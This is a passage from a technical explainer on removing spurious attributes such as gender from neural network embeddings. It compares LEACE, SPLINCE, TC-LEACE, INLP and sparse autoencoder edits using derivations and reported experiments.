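Since q·u = 0 and q·v = 1, the dot product q·x equals b. In the worked example, the edited embedding is u, and the fixed reader correctly gives 1. This edit is called an oblique projection because it moves embeddings along v by an amount it measures along a different direction, q. An oblique projection may even change the data less overall than a perpendicular one. *LEACE* (2023) includes a small dataset on which an oblique projection erases an attribute with half the mean squared change.

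The cost appears when u and v are close to parallel. Samanta and colleagues prove that any linear map P with Pu = u and Pv = 0 must stretch some vector by a factor of at least

(1 − ρ²)^(−1/2)

To see why, we can write u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²)·s, where s is a unit vector perpendicular to v. Applying P deletes the first term, so √(1 − ρ²)·Ps must equal u. Since u has length one, Ps has length 1/√(1 − ρ²). The map must enlarge the part of u perpendicular to v to make up for the part it deletes, and it enlarges any noise or other feature along s by the same factor.

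The oblique map above attains this minimum. At a cosine of 0.5, it stretches vectors by at most 15%, which seems a small distortion for keeping profession intact. The maximum stretch factor rises to 2.3 at a cosine of 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99. At −1 or 1, no such map exists, because u and v lie on the same axis and deleting v also deletes u.

Settling for an approximate result helps less than one might hope. In a more general version of the bound, Samanta and colleagues let the map change u by a distance of up to δ, leave a remnant of v with length up to ε, and stretch vectors by at most K. These limits must satisfy

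δ + |ρ|ε ≥ 1 − K√(1 − ρ²)

If ρ is 0.99 and we allow a stretch of at most 2, the right-hand side is 0.72, so a map that deletes v completely must change u by at least 72% of its length. This also assumes that we know u. The oblique map protects only the directions we specify, and it can move other features further along v than projection ablation would.

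## Does a probe find the spurious feature's own direction?

So far, the deleted direction has been v itself. When researchers instead estimate v from examples in which gender and profession are correlated, the estimate includes some of the profession direction u, even if u and v are perpendicular. The resulting damage is not caused by superposition, and it can be far larger than the damage from a typical overlap between u and v.

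### A direction that mixes two features

Suppose that u and v are perpendicular. The profession feature has strength a in every nurse's biography and 0 in every professor's, and the gender feature has strength b in every woman's biography and 0 in every man's. The simplest estimate of the gender direction is the difference of means, which is the average embedding of the women minus that of the men:

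δ = b·v + aβ·u

Here β is the association, the share of women who are nurses minus the share of men who are. If 88.5% of the women and 11.5% of the men are nurses, β is 0.77. Deleting δ removes this fraction of the profession feature's squared length:

a²β² / (b² + a²β²)

| Association β | Loss if a = b | Loss if a = 2b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.77 | 37% | 70% |
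| 1 | 50% | 80% |

With equal strengths and β = 0.77, the loss is 37%, about 300 times the 0.12% loss from a typical overlap. Collecting more biographies of the same kind doesn't help, because the averages converge to δ.

Part of the gender feature also remains because δ isn't parallel to v. The deletion leaves only one dimension of the plane that contained the perpendicular directions u and v, and what remains of the two features points in opposite directions along it. The next table is for a head that reads along u, ignores gender, and predicts "nurse" for scores above 0.5. It assumes a = b = 1, β = 0.77, and equal numbers of women and men.

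| Biography | Score before | After deleting δ | After mean ablation of δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Male nurse | 1 | 0.63 | 1.06 |
| Female professor | 0 | −0.48 | −0.06 |
| Male professor | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |

After the deletion, the head classifies female nurses as professors. Mean ablation keeps all four decisions correct, but female nurses and male professors lie 0.07 from the threshold instead of 0.5. The head's scores did not depend on gender before, but after either change they are lower for women than for men in the same occupation.

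If β is 1, as in the training set of male professors and female nurses, the two groups are at the same point. No method can identify which part of δ is gender from that set alone.

When the data include some male nurses and female professors, researchers can compare women with men within one occupation. Among nurses alone, the difference of means is exactly b·v, assuming that female and male nurses' biographies differ in nothing else. The comparison also depends on the rarest group. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recommend this approach for image classifiers and warn that the estimate otherwise mixes confounding and causal concepts. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) instead estimates the spurious and causal directions together, while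 Holstege and colleagues use task labels to protect the causal feature.

The same contamination appears outside biographies. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) illustrates an age direction that also encodes gender because most of the old people in the examples were men. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) sought a direction for successful reasoning about contradictions. But the models succeeded almost only when they answered "contradiction", so the difference of means was bound to capture a preference for that answer.

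This probably also explains some of the harm in the blond-hair experiment. Erogullari and colleagues put the white box in 50% of photographs with a timestamp and 10% of those without, then estimated the timestamp direction with a formula that reduces to a difference of means. Because the box was 40 percentage points more common in photographs with a timestamp, the estimated direction would include some of the box's direction even if the network represented the two in perpendicular directions.

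### Three directions for one attribute

The feature's own direction v is the change in the embedding when only gender changes. The difference of means δ also includes everything else that differs on average between women and men. A probe's weight vector w differs from both, because it is trained to separate the groups, and the direction that best separates them need not be v.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, relate w to δ through the Fisher discriminant, a classical linear classifier with the weights

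w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ

The matrix Σ is the within-group covariance, which describes how embeddings vary among women and among men. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions in which people of the same gender differ a lot.

Profession is such a direction. In the example with β = 0.77, its variance within each gender is 0.885 × 0.115, or about 0.10. If the embedding also has noise of variance σ² in every direction, the probe's weight on u, relative to its weight on v, is

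βσ² / (σ² + 0.10)

As noise increases, this ratio rises from near zero, where the probe nearly finds v, towards β, where it nearly finds δ. At σ² = 0.25, deleting w removes 23% of the profession feature's squared length, while deleting δ removes 37%, so a probe can be less contaminated than the difference of means.

But probe weights go wrong in another way when u and v overlap. A noise-free probe that ignores profession must have weights perpendicular to u, so they point along q, the vector in the oblique projection, rather than v. Projecting out q leaves u intact but turns v into ρu. Gender then adds a weak profession signal, which any head that reads profession will pick up.

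Statisticians call w a filter, and they call the direction that a signal adds to the data a pattern. Multiplying a filter by the overall covariance of the embeddings converts it into a pattern. In a two-dimensional simulation in *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), the classifier weights diverged from the true concept direction, while the pattern recovered it. But the other variation in that simulation was random, so nothing was confounded with the concept. Sadeghi and Becker show that the conversion turns the Fisher weights back into δ, including the part of δ that comes from profession.

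The difference of means, δ, is parallel to the gender direction v when women and men differ on average only in gender. The probe's weights are parallel to δ when embeddings vary equally in every direction within each gender. All three directions are parallel when both conditions hold, which is unlikely in a real embedding.

Sadeghi and Becker also compared directions in three language models. For truthfulness and sentiment, they looked for the direction that best detected the concept and the one that most changed the model's behaviour when added to its embeddings. Of the two, the direction that most changed behaviour was closer to the difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They added directions instead of deleting them, but the result is still a reason not to treat a good probe's weights as the feature's direction.

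*Probing the Probes* (2025) points out that even a highly accurate probe may not have learned the target concept, because it can rely on features that correlate with the concept instead.

### Using profession when gender would suffice

Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe may use profession even if gender alone classifies every training example correctly. Their paper is the founding result on this problem.

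Their lemma assumes conditions that favor the probe. The embedding stores concept and task features in separate coordinates, and the concept's coordinates alone are enough for perfect accuracy. The probe is a max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the closest training example. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if training continues long enough.

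According to the lemma, the max-margin probe will give profession some weight if profession features can separate the women from the men among the few examples closest to the best gender-only boundary.

The proof works by tilting the gender-only weight vector towards profession by a small angle θ. The tilt multiplies the gender part of each score by cos θ, a loss of about θ²/2. It also adds a profession part proportional to sin θ, or about θ, which has the right sign for all the examples closest to the boundary. For small angles the gain exceeds the loss, so these examples move farther from the boundary. The other examples were already farther away, and a small enough tilt keeps them outside the new margin, so the margin grows.

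Suppose gender strength is 1 for female nurses, 2 for female professors, −1 for male professors and −2 for male nurses, while profession strength is 1 for nurses and −1 for professors. The gender-only boundary has a margin of 1. The max-margin probe weights profession half as much as gender, which raises the margin to 1.34. Deleting the probe's weight vector removes 20% of the profession feature's squared length.

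Adding thousands more female professors with strength 2 would not change the probe, because only the closest examples affect it. But adding one with strength 1 would reduce the probe's weight on profession to zero. The lemma's condition seems fragile here only because profession has a single dimension in the example. When task content has hundreds of dimensions, some combination of them can probably separate the few closest examples by coincidence.

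### Repeating the projection

Iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues used on word vectors, repeatedly trains a probe and projects out its direction until newly trained probes fail.

Kumar and colleagues prove that if the first probe relies on both concept and task features, the first projection mixes them, and later projections can't undo this. If the probe relies on task features alone, the first projection damages those and leaves the concept untouched. Each round that deletes a new direction reduces the embeddings' norm, so enough rounds can destroy all the information in them.

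Even if INLP's first round deleted exactly v, a new probe could still predict gender from profession with 88.5% accuracy when β = 0.77 and the dataset has equal numbers of women and men. INLP would then delete profession too, because gender stays predictable on that dataset as long as profession remains. This part of the damage comes from the goal of making gender unpredictable, not from a badly estimated direction.

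Overlap between the profession direction u and the gender direction v can also lead to a second round of projection, even when profession and gender are not associated in the data. Projecting out a noise-free probe's weights q leaves only u in the plane of u and v, and u then carries both profession and a trace of gender. The next probe finds that trace, and projecting out u deletes profession completely.

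Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove a closely related result in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*. They take two independent variables, S and N, and let the sign of S be the concept. If the embedding is (S, N), INLP needs one round. If it is (S + aN, N) with a nonzero a, INLP needs two, even though the change of coordinates is reversible and a suitable one-direction edit would still remove the concept. Needing many rounds of INLP therefore doesn't show that a gender feature occupies many dimensions, since some rounds may be removing leftovers and correlated features.

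Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept. They trained each classifier on examples that all had the same value of the concept, then kept the classifier fixed. An ideal removal method would leave its accuracy unchanged. They varied κ, the proportion of examples in INLP's training data whose task and concept labels match. A κ of 0.5 means the labels are uncorrelated. When both labels are balanced, β = 2κ − 1.

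| Dataset | Task | Concept to remove | Accuracy after INLP, for κ above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence contradicts another | Negation words | Chance |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Whether a tweet mentions another user | Author's gender | Below 60% |
| Twitter-AAE | Sentiment of a tweet | Author's race | Below 60% |

On a synthetic task, accuracy fell to 50% at every κ, including 0.5, and fell faster at higher values. The drop at 0.5 suggests that repeated projection can eventually reduce accuracy this far even without any correlation, as the theorem allows. The heads stayed fixed in these tests, so retraining them might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

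Ravfogel and colleagues suggested stopping INLP when task accuracy drops, but this can leave a classifier that relies more on the unwanted concept. In the synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the unwanted concept was sentence length. At κ = 0.8, accuracy dropped at iteration 27. By then, changing a sentence's length changed the predicted probability by about 25%, more than before INLP began. The head in the table of scores that began to penalise women changed in a similar way.

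### What a drop in accuracy shows

Researchers also delete directions to find out what a model uses. In amnesic probing, they remove a property with INLP and treat a drop in task accuracy as evidence that the model relied on it. Kumar and colleagues found large drops in classifiers that had never used the property, so the inference is invalid when the property correlates with features the model does use. They propose testing the removal method on a classifier known to ignore the property, to see whether the classifier changes.

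If accuracy doesn't drop after a probe's direction is deleted, that is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of an embedding (y, y) that stores the same value twice. A probe may use the first copy while the model uses the second, so deleting the probe's direction changes nothing even though the model depends on y. Jiang trained small networks to track quantities such as whether a string contains an odd number of ones so far. On that task and a related one, deleting one probe direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%, and newly trained probes still recovered the quantity.

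Deleting the many directions found by INLP removed 78–98% of the above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, while deleting the same number of random directions removed less than 4%. This is good evidence that the networks relied on the quantity, partly because the quantity was itself the correct answer to the task. The comparison would be less informative for gender and profession, because INLP selects directions that predict gender, including profession directions, and random deletion doesn't favor such directions.

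INLP sometimes reduces a model's accuracy less than random projections do. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the BERT experiments, INLP needed 779 projections to remove grammatical relations and 765 to remove fine-grained parts of speech, in a space of 768 dimensions. Word-prediction accuracy fell to 8.7% and 14.6%, respectively, but equal numbers of random projections reduced it further, to 4.7% and 4.9%. Mean projection passed this test, but the test can't show whether it removed only the grammatical property, because a difference of means also contains whatever correlates with that property.

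Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, designed a more direct test in reply to this line of criticism. In "The boy with the keys locks the door", for example, the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". The researchers edited BERT's representation of whether the subject was singular or plural, and used separate probes to measure the effect on each noun's number. They trained those probes on data in which the two nouns' numbers were independent, so that a probe could not infer one from the other. They left the natural correlation in the data used to fit the edits.

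At its best setting, INLP scored 0.78 out of 1 for preserving the other noun's grammatical number, but 0.33 for removing the subject's. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers to switch the subject's number instead of erasing it, scored 0.72 for preserving the other noun's number and 1.00 for switching the subject's. Canby and colleagues conclude that the worst problems come from erasure, not from probe-based edits in general.

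That seems plausible, but the removal scores may exaggerate the difference. A perfect score for erasure required the measuring probe to give singular and plural equal probability, and the probe had not been trained on embeddings without grammatical number. Canby and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch as a possible explanation. They also checked only one other property, so the 0.78 does not measure how much other information INLP removed.

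## Can a more careful linear eraser avoid the damage?

INLP damages embeddings by repeatedly deleting directions that also encode other features. Newer linear erasers instead compute a single edit from the covariances between the embeddings and the labels. They take seconds to fit and need no learned dictionary, so a sparse autoencoder has to outperform them to be worth using.

### LEACE in three steps

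LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, takes a set of embeddings with gender labels and produces a fixed affine map. The map has three steps:

1. Whiten the embeddings: subtract their average μ, then rescale the space so that they vary equally in every direction.
2. Find the direction in which the whitened embeddings covary with gender, and project it out.
3. Undo the whitening and add μ back.

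For an attribute with two values, these steps combine into

x′ = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·δ)] δ

Here δ is the difference between the mean embeddings of women's and men's biographies, and w is the weight vector of the Fisher probe. LEACE measures each biography's embedding along w and subtracts a multiple of δ.

This edit gives women and men the same average embedding. *LEACE* proves that equal averages are necessary and sufficient for linear guardedness, which here means that no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss. They are sufficient because a linear predictor's average convex loss over a group is at least its loss on the group's average embedding. If the two averages are equal, the predictor gives the same output for both, so always predicting that output does at least as well.

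LEACE is the affine map that achieves linear guardedness with the smallest mean-square change to the embeddings. The hope is that a small edit will spare other information. But the calculation has no term for profession, and δ still includes some of the profession direction whenever β is not zero.

In the earlier example (perpendicular u and v, equal strengths, no noise, equal numbers of women and men, and β = 0.77), w is parallel to v, so LEACE measures gender perfectly. It subtracts half of δ from every woman's embedding and adds half to every man's. The scores from a head that reads along u therefore fall by 0.385 for women and rise by 0.385 for men. Female nurses fall from 1 to 0.62 and male professors rise from 0 to 0.39, both close to the threshold of 0.5. Mean ablation of δ put them at 0.57 and 0.43, so LEACE helps only slightly.

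The damage was small when *LEACE* erased gender from BERT embeddings of the biographies from all the occupations. Accuracy on occupation fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women and men in the same occupation fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the head raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. The gap can widen again because linear guardedness holds only over the dataset as a whole.

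The choice of w matters more inside a frozen network. The researchers erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models, using either LEACE or spectral attribute removal (SAL), which removes the same covariance directions by orthogonal projection. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. As in the BERT experiments, some of the increase must come from losing the part-of-speech information, so the gap between LEACE and SAL is better evidence of collateral damage than either increase alone.

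### Protecting the covariance with the task

Holstege and colleagues' eraser, SPLINCE, removes the embedding's covariance with gender, as LEACE does, but also leaves its covariance with profession unchanged. When there are only two professions, nurse and professor, this preserves the difference between their average embeddings. Of the maps that meet both constraints, SPLINCE is the one that changes the embeddings least. Such a map exists unless the two covariances are parallel.

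They tested this on a series of training sets drawn from the biographies, each with a stronger association between gender and being a professor, and on a test set in which the two were independent. When 90% of the labels matched (β = 0.8), LEACE kept 7% of the squared length of the embeddings' covariance with profession, SAL kept 0.1%, and SPLINCE kept all of it by construction. After they retrained the head with a penalty on large weights, SPLINCE gave higher overall and worst-group accuracy than the other two, and its lead grew as the association strengthened. The same pattern appeared in a test that removed information about a comment's language from embeddings of toxic and harmless comments.

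The lead disappeared as Holstege and colleagues weakened the penalty, which their theorem on refitting predicts. LEACE, SAL and SPLINCE all delete δ, so an unregularised linear head refitted after any of them makes the same predictions. SPLINCE rearranges the information that remains but recovers nothing that LEACE lost. In the two-feature example, SPLINCE's scores are LEACE's stretched by a factor of about 2.5 around the threshold, which a new head can undo.

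On the full dataset of 28 occupations, where gender and occupation are less strongly associated, SPLINCE had little advantage over LEACE, even with a fixed head. Accuracy was 81.3% before the edit, 81.1% after either SPLINCE or LEACE, and 78.4% after SAL.

Preserving a covariance also doesn't guarantee that a frozen model will behave as before. Holstege and colleagues edited the last layer of three Llama models to remove gender stereotypes about occupations while keeping factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". They estimated how much each kind of information multiplied the odds that the model would continue with "he" instead of "she".

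| Model | Factual effect before | After LEACE | After SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.0 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

Both erasers reduced the stereotype effect from between 3.6 and 4.0 to slightly below 1, where 1 means no effect. SPLINCE always kept a larger factual effect than LEACE, but in two of the models it raised the effect above its original value. When Holstege and colleagues edited the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B, the factual effect reached 78. An oblique map may have to stretch some directions to protect others, which could explain the increase, but Holstege and colleagues did not test this.

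An independent comparison by Pont and Garth (2026), *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, was less favourable to both methods. They reduced BERT embeddings of surgeons' and nurses' biographies to 128 dimensions, then retrained linear heads. β is about 0.77, based on the group sizes they give. Worst-group accuracy was 78.8% without an edit, 59.5% after LEACE and 59.0% after SPLINCE. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is the spurious feature and β is about 0.84, worst-group accuracy fell from 56.5% to 13.7% after either eraser.

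On the biographies, overall accuracy also fell after LEACE, from 96.8% to 76.6%. Male nurses and female surgeons together make up less than 12% of the test set, so most of the new errors must be on female nurses and male surgeons. These groups are closest to the threshold in the two-feature example.

### Why global and within-label erasure conflict

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, show that this damage comes from the goal of linear guardedness. They study hospitals that share embeddings of medical images for one diagnosis and want to hide another attribute. Their argument starts by splitting the covariance that LEACE removes. Let q be the share of nurses in the data, s₁ the share of women among nurses and s₀ the share of women among professors. Let c₁ and c₀ be the covariances between embedding and gender within each occupation, and μ₁ and μ₀ the average embeddings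 of nurses and professors. Then

covariance with gender = q·c₁ + (1 − q)·c₀ + q(1 − q)(s₁ − s₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The first two terms are the within-label part, which reflects how women's and men's biographies differ within an occupation. The last term is the part carried by the task, which exists because nurses' embeddings differ from professors' and a larger share of nurses than professors are women. To cancel the total, LEACE must either remove the difference between nurses and professors or create a within-label difference that offsets it.

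The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose that a linear score averages g₁ for nurses and g₀ for professors, and that within each occupation its average is the same for women and men. Since the share of nurses is higher by β among women than among men, women's average score exceeds men's by

β(g₁ − g₀)

Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so if β is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀, and the score carries no linear information about occupation. An edit therefore can't make gender linearly unpredictable both overall and within occupations while keeping a linear signal for occupation.

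SPLINCE is designed to keep that signal, so it must leave gender linearly readable within at least one occupation. A similar conflict applies to nonlinear erasers. He et al. prove that if an edited embedding is fully independent of gender but still informative about occupation, it must contain some information about gender once the occupation is known.

They also calculate that female nurses become harder to distinguish from male professors. Assume that a head's scores are normally distributed with equal spread in all four groups, and that within each gender the averages for nurses and professors are Δ standard deviations apart. If imposing linear guardedness only shifts the groups' averages, the separation between female nurses and male professors shrinks to (1 − β)Δ, while that between male nurses and female professors grows to (1 + β)Δ. With Δ = 2 and β = 0.77, the probability of ranking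 a female nurse above a male professor falls from 0.92 to 0.63. When women and men are equally numerous, these pairs make up 78% of all comparisons between a nurse and a professor, so the gain on the rarer pairs of male nurses and female professors can't make up for the loss.

### Erasing within each label

He and colleagues propose removing only the within-label part. Their eraser, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), computes c₁ and c₀ separately and whitens the embeddings. It then projects out the one or two directions that these covariances span and undoes the whitening. Fitting the eraser requires both labels for each example, but the result is a single affine map that can be applied without labels. On the fitting data, women and men in the same occupation then have the same average embedding. Gender remains predictable overall to the extent that occupation predicts it.

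The table shows the scores of the fixed head in the two-feature example, where the threshold is 0.5.

| Biography | Before | LEACE | SPLINCE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Male nurse | 1 | 1.39 | 2.67 | 1 |
| Female professor | 0 | −0.39 | −1.67 | 0 |
| Male professor | 0 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0 |

Here c₁ and c₀ point along v, as does the difference of means among nurses alone, so TC-LEACE leaves the profession feature intact. In real data, TC-LEACE would also remove some of any other difference between women and men in the same occupation, such as a difference in specialty.

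### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

The main experiment uses 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task is to detect pneumothorax, air trapped around a lung. The attribute to remove is the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain the air. Classifiers are known to use the tube as a shortcut. Of the 3,196 images with a pneumothorax, 1,253 show a tube, compared with 170 of the other images. β is about 0.77.

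He and colleagues embedded the images with RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest radiographs, and divided the data by patient. They fitted the erasers on one part of the data, trained the probes for chest tubes on another and tested everything on a third. All values in the table are AUROCs.

| What is predicted | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear head | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
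| Treated pneumothorax only, linear head | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Untreated pneumothorax only, linear head | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, across all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, best probe | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The second and third rows compare cases with images that show neither a pneumothorax nor a tube. LEACE lowered the linear head's AUROC by 0.176, and most of the drop came from treated patients, as the theory predicts. The neural network's AUROC fell by only 0.021, so most of the information about pneumothorax remained in a form that a linear head could not use.

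TC-LEACE reduced the linear loss to 0.042 with about the same leakage within diagnoses. Part of this gain could come from the head keeping its shortcut, but the head also detected untreated cases, whose images contain no tubes, better than it did after LEACE. Two other image models, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, gave similar results.

The overall AUROC for tubes is misleading on its own. The within-diagnosis rows show that the LEACE embeddings still contain information about tubes beyond the diagnosis. Yet their overall AUROC is only 0.804, while predicting tubes from the diagnosis alone would give (1 + β)/2, here 0.886. TC-LEACE also looks worse than LEACE on the overall measure, because TC-LEACE deliberately keeps the association with tubes that the diagnosis carries.

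TC-LEACE depends heavily on the rarest group, images with a tube but no pneumothorax. Each fit had only about 100 of these to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. Among patients without a pneumothorax, a linear probe for tubes scored 0.651 after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.608 after LEACE. When He and colleagues instead fitted the erasers on the same embeddings that they released, the probe scored 0.502 after TC-LEACE and 0.564 after LEACE. The within-label guarantee therefore works as designed on the fitting data, but it transfers poorly to new patients when the sample is small.

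A global correction can make tubes easier to detect. Post-hoc orthogonalisation, an older method, uses each image's tube label to subtract the average difference between images with and without tubes. After this edit, a neural network's AUROC for detecting tubes among images with the same diagnosis rose from 0.877 to 0.944.

### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

He and colleagues couldn't tell from a single medical pair how the results depend on β, so they also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "wearing earrings". They tested embeddings from four image models on 85 pairs, each made up of a task and an attribute to remove. The absolute value of β ranged from 0 to 0.684 across the pairs.

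LEACE caused a larger loss when the association was stronger. On comparisons between people who differ in the removed attribute, which account for about three-quarters or more of the linear head's total loss, the loss averaged 0.011 to 0.014 of AUROC over all pairs, depending on the image model, and 0.031 to 0.039 in the third of pairs with the strongest associations. The paper's formula, which uses only the unedited embeddings, explained 92% to 96% of the variation in this loss across pairs. Much of the damage to a linear head can therefore be estimated before applying LEACE.

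TC-LEACE removed about two-thirds of that loss for the third of pairs with the strongest association and made almost no difference for the middle third. For the weakest third it was slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can delete two directions instead of one. The average improvement over all 85 pairs was only about 0.007. In the test that He and colleagues had specified in advance, the reduction in loss was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, with p-values from 0.056 to 0.109. The evidence for a large benefit therefore comes mainly from the radiographs. Even the strongest third of the CelebA pairs had an average association of only 0.23.

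### Nonlinear leakage and the need for labels

None of these erasers hides an attribute from a nonlinear probe. After LEACE, new linear probes on CelebA reached an average AUROC of only 0.538 to 0.554 for the removed attribute, but small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903. When the probes also received the task label, the edited embeddings retained 92% to 97% of the original within-label leakage. Pont and Garth found the same on biographies of surgeons and nurses. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a neural network scored 98.9 for gender before LEACE and 98.1 after. Even linear probes scored 95.1 when Pont and Garth trained a separate one for each occupation.

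Nonlinear erasers are meant to close this gap. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) trains an encoder to minimise a measure of nonlinear dependence on the attribute while maximising the same measure for the task. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) learns a code that is independent of the attribute, and a decoder that reconstructs the embedding from the code and a chosen attribute value. Both methods are designed for independence over the whole population, so they also conflict with within-label erasure.

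As a compromise, Pont and Garth trained a small neural network to disentangle gender from occupation before applying LEACE. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.5% to 81.6%, above the 78.8% of the unedited embeddings, but the separate linear probes for each occupation still scored 95.8. The method therefore works well for making a classifier fairer but poorly for hiding gender.

All the linear methods need attribute labels for fitting. SPLINCE also needs task labels, and TC-LEACE needs both labels on the same examples, including enough examples of the rare label combinations. Researchers who have such data could also balance the four groups before fitting ordinary LEACE. Balancing makes β zero in the fitting data and removes the part of the covariance carried by the task, but LEACE's guarantee then holds only for the balanced population. If the researchers control the classifier, they could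 instead train its head on the balanced data without using an eraser.

None of the three erasers works on the training set of only male professors and female nurses, where β is 1. LEACE removes all linear information about profession. SPLINCE has no solution because the covariance it must delete is parallel to the one it must keep. TC-LEACE leaves the embeddings unchanged because gender doesn't vary within either profession.

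## How does editing a sparse autoencoder latent differ from removing a direction?

LEACE and similar methods subtract a multiple of a fixed direction from each embedding, and that multiple is a linear function of the embedding. Editing a sparse autoencoder latent also subtracts a multiple of a fixed direction, but a nonlinear network trained without labels computes the multiple.

### From embedding to latents and back

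A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two layers. The first, the encoder, gives every latent an activation. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, computed the activations as

z = ReLU(W(x − x₀) + t)

The matrix W has one row of weights per latent, the list t has one offset per latent, and x₀ is a constant vector. Before the ReLU, each latent's score has the same form as a linear probe's score. After the ReLU, a latent is either inactive or has a positive activation.

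The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the embedding from the activations:

x̂ = x₀ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Here dᵢ is the unit-length decoder direction of latent i. The encoder determines when a latent fires and how strongly, and the decoder determines what the latent adds to the embedding. A latent's encoder weights need not be parallel to its decoder direction.

Training adjusts both layers to minimise

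‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with the latents' activations and so pushes most of them to zero on any given input. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the decoder directions need a fixed length because the network could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

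*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

The SAEs that Marks and colleagues used for their biography classifiers have 64 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions for Pythia-70M, and 8 times as many for Gemma-2-2B. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token.

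### Separating more features than dimensions

When a dictionary has more directions than the embedding has dimensions, many sets of activations produce the same embedding. Bricken and colleagues compare finding the right set to inverting "a very rectangular matrix", which is possible only because the answer is sparse.

For example, three directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ at 120° to one another in a plane sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three activations leaves the embedding unchanged. The embedding d₁ + d₂ therefore has the codes (1, 1, 0), (2, 2, 1) and infinitely many others, but only (1, 1, 0) has no negative entries and at most two nonzero ones. Every other point in the plane also has exactly one such code, so sparse coding can recover three features from two dimensions as long as the three never all occur together.

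An SAE's encoder can't do this perfectly. Latent 1 should have an activation of 1 on d₁, on d₁ + d₂ and on d₁ + d₃. Because the ReLU doesn't change positive scores, the latent's weights would have to be perpendicular to both d₂ and d₃, and only the zero vector is perpendicular to both. If the weights are d₁ itself, the activation is correct when feature 1 occurs alone but only 0.5 when feature 2 occurs with it. Doubling the weights corrects the second case but raises the activation in the first to 2.

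*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves, more generally, that an encoder made of one linear layer and a nonlinearity must miss some sparse codes that are recoverable in principle. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes this as a trade-off for speed, since the encoder produces a code in a single pass instead of solving an optimisation problem for every input. Bricken and colleagues accepted a weaker method partly because they worried that a stronger one might find features that the language model itself cannot access.

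### The edit, step by step

To remove latent i from an embedding x:

1. Encode x to get the activations z.
2. Decode them to get x̂, and record the reconstruction error ε = x − x̂.
3. Set zᵢ to zero and decode again, which gives x̂ − zᵢdᵢ.
4. Add ε back.

The reconstruction and its error sum to x, so the result is

x′ = x − zᵢdᵢ

If the latent does not fire, the edit leaves the embedding unchanged. Editing several latents subtracts the sum of their contributions, and the order doesn't matter because every activation is computed from the original embedding x. The edit also has no strength to tune, which *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) gives as a reason for choosing it.

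Without step 4, the result would be x − zᵢdᵢ − ε, so even removing a latent that never fires would change the embedding. Losing ε would often change the embedding more than the intended edit does. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the embeddings, which leaves up to 35% in the error.

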